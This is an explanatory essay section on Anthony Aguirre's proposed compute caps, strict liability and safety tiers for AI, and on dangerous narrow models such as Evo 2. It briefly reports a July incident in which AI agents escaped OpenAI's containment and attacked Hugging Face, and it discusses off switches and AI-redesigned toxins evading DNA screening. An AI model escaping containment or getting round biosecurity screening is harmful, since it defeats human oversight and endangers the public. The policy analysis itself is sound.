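Developers can easily turn a tool into an agent, as with Drexler's services. *LLMs as a planning overhang* warns that language models good at planning could speed up the arrival of capable agents. If a law allowed better and better advisers, people would be building most of what a dangerous agent needs, and someone who broke the law could quickly add the rest.

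Developers can also make a general model narrower. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed texts about dangerous biology from the training data of small language models. The models did no worse on unrelated subjects. It was very hard to teach them the removed subject afterwards, even by training them on 300 million word fragments of such text. But they could still use dangerous information given to them in a document, so filtering can leave a model able to reason about whatever a search engine finds.

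Aguirre suggests a compromise in which developers use half their compute for general training and half for a few specialities. The resulting system would be superhuman in its specialities and close to human elsewhere. This could be very useful, because even jobs that seem narrow often need broad knowledge. His example is driving, which requires a lot of knowledge about the world to do safely. But it would be hard to say whether such a system was narrow.

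Other models are clearly narrow and still dangerous. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute released in 2025, was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA and can write new sequences. That September, researchers at the institute and Stanford reported that they had used Evo models to design about 300 complete genomes for a virus that infects bacteria, 16 of which produced working viruses. Such viruses can't infect people and might help treat resistant infections, but in principle someone could try similar methods on a human virus.

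Evo 2's developers had therefore left viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of its training data. James Black and colleagues then trained it further on 110 human viruses, and it became better at predicting the sequences of other viruses. But it remained poor at recognising mutations that help the coronavirus evade immunity, scoring 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. So people can partly undo this kind of filtering too, at least when they can download the model.

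Specialised tools can also weaken other defences. In October 2025 Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI could redesign known toxins so that the software that screens DNA orders missed many of them. After a fix, the software caught about 97% of the redesigned toxins most likely to work. None of these models could plan a takeover, so a law that restricted only general agents would not cover them.

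### Aguirre's caps, liability and tiers

Aguirre would enforce the line with limits on compute, stricter liability and graded safety requirements. He would cap training at 10²⁷ FLOP and running a system at 10²⁰ FLOP per second. Developers would have to report training above 10²⁵ FLOP or running a system above 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. When he proposed this in March 2025, he said no existing model had reached the training cap. That cap is 1,000 times higher than the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, but enforcing it would rely on similar tracking of chips.

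He counts training compute broadly. If a small model learns from a large model's output, the small model's total includes the compute used to train the large one. This stops a company from using an oversized model to train a small one and reporting only the small one's compute. The rule would also ban a simple translation app that had learned from a model above the cap. But discarded experiments don't count, so a company could use far more than 10²⁷ FLOP looking for the best way to train a model.

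The running cap equals the full output of roughly 100,000 H100 chips. That would limit a system that used a whole data centre at once, but it would still allow many agents to run. If a model needs two trillion operations for each word fragment and each agent produces 100 fragments a second, the 1,200 agents in the Hugging Face incident would have used 2.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, about a quarter of one percent of the cap.

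The training cap would weaken as methods improved, like the limits in MIRI's treaty. Aguirre cites a study that found the compute needed for a given result in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. He concedes that at that rate a cap wouldn't stay useful for very long, although an international agency could lower it.

The caps don't restrict Evo 2, because training it took an estimated 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations (FLOP), which is below even the reporting threshold. The estimate is based on the model's 40 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) and the usual figure of about six operations per parameter for each letter of training data.

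Liability is more selective, because Aguirre's stricter rules would apply only to systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent. Someone who sues a developer today usually has to show that it was careless. Aguirre would make developers of these systems pay for any harm the systems caused, even if the developers had been careful. Everyone responsible for such a system would share the liability, executives could face criminal charges in the worst cases, and a judge could order dangerous work to stop. Under these rules, Hugging Face could have claimed damages after the July attack without proving that OpenAI's containment was poor.

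Developers could avoid this stricter liability by showing that a system was weak, narrow, passive, provably safe, or at least ten times below the compute caps. To count as passive, a system must have very little ability to act "even under modest modification", so a company could not just remove an agent's tools and call it passive. But adding tools is a modest modification, so few capable general models would qualify. The definition could exclude many of the question-answering systems that Aguirre hopes to keep.

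The threat of damages is also a weak deterrent against the worst disasters, since nobody could sue after human extinction. Aguirre accepts that liability isn't the right way to prevent large-scale risks, and proposes safety tiers for that purpose.

| System | What it is strong in | What the tiers would require | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Intelligence | Nothing before training, and perhaps a safety case before release | No, because it is narrow |
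| Evo 2 | Intelligence | The same, unless regulators moved it to a higher tier | No, because it is narrow |
| A chatbot that reasons like an expert | Generality and intelligence | Registration before training, then a safety case and independent audits before release | Probably not, if it counts as passive |
| A general coding agent below the caps | All three | Approval before training, then a guaranteed limit on risk and an off switch that nobody can remove | Yes, without a safety guarantee |
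| A general agent above either cap | All three | A ban until countries agree to lift the cap | It would be illegal anyway |

The tiers would cover today's leading agents, most of which the running cap alone would miss, but they might cover too many. Nobody can yet guarantee that a general agent will stay under control, so companies might have to withdraw coding agents that millions of people use. A government would find such a withdrawal much harder to impose than a limit on systems nobody has built.

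The tiers have the opposite problem for dangerous biology, because developers could train a virus-design model without permission and thieves could steal it before a regulator saw it. Aguirre says in a footnote that an expert virology system belongs in a higher tier even if it is narrow and passive, but he doesn't list which other subjects do. He does refuse to exempt models that anyone can download.

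Compute is easier to measure than generality, so companies would probably dispute the tiers more than the caps. A company might sell legal, medical and programming versions of one general model and claim that each is narrow. Aguirre's definition should rule this out, because it requires a narrow system to have a fixed scope that its developers designed and trained it for. To apply that definition, inspectors would need to see how the company trained the model as well as what it sells.
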